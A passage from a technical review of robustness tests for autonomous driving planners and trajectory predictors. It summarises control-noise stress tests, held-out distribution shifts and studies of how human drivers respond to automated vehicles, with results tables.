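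Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, perturb the ego vehicle's own controls. A simulated car normally does exactly what the planner commands, but a real one has imperfect steering and may meet a crosswind. They add noise to the commanded acceleration and steering rate in two forms. One is independent at each step. The other drifts according to

x_{k+1} = x_k − θ · x_k · dt + σ · √dt · e_k,

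where x is the current error, e is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1, σ sets the strength and θ = 2 per second pulls the error back towards zero. An error of this kind typically persists for about half a second.

At the highest level, σ for acceleration is 1.5 in both forms, but the drifting error has a standard deviation of about σ/√(2θ), or 0.75 m/s², half that of the independent noise. It still changes the car's speed more, because successive errors tend to point the same way. Over four seconds at ten steps a second, without any correction, the speed would typically change by about 0.9 m/s with independent noise and 1.4 m/s with drift.

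The scores below are for nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic.

| Planner | No noise | Independent noise, highest level | Drifting noise, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |

Four of the five planners are within about four points of each other without noise, but they are up to 34 points apart with drift. The test shows that planners differ in how well they recover from control errors.

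The noise test doesn't show how the planners would perform in a real car. Canevaro and colleagues describe the noise as a standardised stress test, not a faithful model of any hardware. At the highest noise level, independent noise makes the commanded acceleration jump by about 2 m/s² from one step to the next, which would be a strange fault in a working car. CaRL is the only planner trained by reinforcement learning, and its training included random exploration, so the test may resemble its training more than the others'. To predict performance on the road, a tester would have to measure a particular car's errors and use those as the noise.

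The other half of *Shift & Drift* tests the planners in new places, using 1,182 nuPlan scenarios converted from drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco. Many of the scenarios are crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. With replayed traffic, CaRL scored 72.57, PDM-Closed scored 48.07, and the other three planners scored between 34 and 37.

These scenes are real, but how they are simulated affects the result. PLUTO's score rose from 36.74 to 63.03 when IDM vehicles replaced the replayed ones. The human drivers in these recordings scored about 65 under nuPlan's usual safety thresholds and about 90 after Canevaro and colleagues relaxed those thresholds. A tester who changes the traffic may also have to change what counts as a failure.

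Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, create shifts for trajectory predictors by dividing about 45,000 Waymo scenes in three ways. In each case they hold out about 15% for testing:

- *EgoSafeShift* holds out the scenes that are riskiest for the ego vehicle, using a version of the SafeShift score.
- *Environments* holds out unusual road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long, straight roads.
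- *BackgroundAgents* holds out scenes with the most road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle, and deletes those road users from the test scenes.

The table gives the change from familiar to held-out scenes, averaged over five predictors. Final error is the distance between the recorded end point and the end point of the best of six forecasts.

| Test | Final error | Collision rate |
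|---|---|---|
| Random split | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| *EgoSafeShift* | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| *Environments* | +13.0% | −5.4% |
| *BackgroundAgents* | +21.1% | −21.9% |

Only the first kind of shift made forecasts collide more often. A predictor can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which shift the tester chooses and which error they measure. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per split, so small differences between predictors may be due to chance.

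Deleting irrelevant road users can explain only part of the largest increase in error, 21.1%. One of the five predictors takes only the ego vehicle's own past as input, yet its final error still rose by 12.3%, so the held-out scenes must be harder for some other reason. Although the deletion should leave a good forecast unchanged, the full 21.1% is therefore not evidence that predictors rely on the wrong vehicles. Collisions also fell, which is unsurprising when there are fewer vehicles to hit.

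Navarro and colleagues prefer splits of real data, partly because implausible simulated motion may cause a predictor to fail under an adversarial attack. Their own *BackgroundAgents* test avoids impossible accelerations, but a crowded street with most of its traffic removed may itself be an unusual scene.

### Drivers may treat automated cars differently

Even a large collection of human crashes might not represent the traffic a self-driving car will meet. The distribution p(Y | X, M) depends on the past X and the map M, but other drivers may also respond to the ego vehicle's type and how they expect it to behave.

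*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. Another study it reviews suggests that drivers may exploit automated vehicles by merging abruptly in front of them. Other researchers doubt this, and argue that people respond to how much they trust the technology rather than to how the car drives. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles, though their car-following did not differ significantly. It also reviews a study in which people changed their behaviour only when they could see that a vehicle was automated.

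Some of these differences may come from where researchers collected the data. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) raises this problem for the automated vehicles' own driving. These vehicles left shorter time gaps to the vehicle ahead at medium and high speeds, but the high-speed recordings came from motorways, so the shorter gaps may partly reflect the road. The same problem can distort comparisons of how people drive around automated vehicles.

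An experiment can keep the road the same while varying how the automated car behaves. In the driving simulator study *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people's acceleration differed significantly depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. If this also happens on real roads, changing the planner changes the traffic around it. A more cautious version of the software might encounter more drivers who push in front of it, and logs collected with the previous version would contain too few of them.
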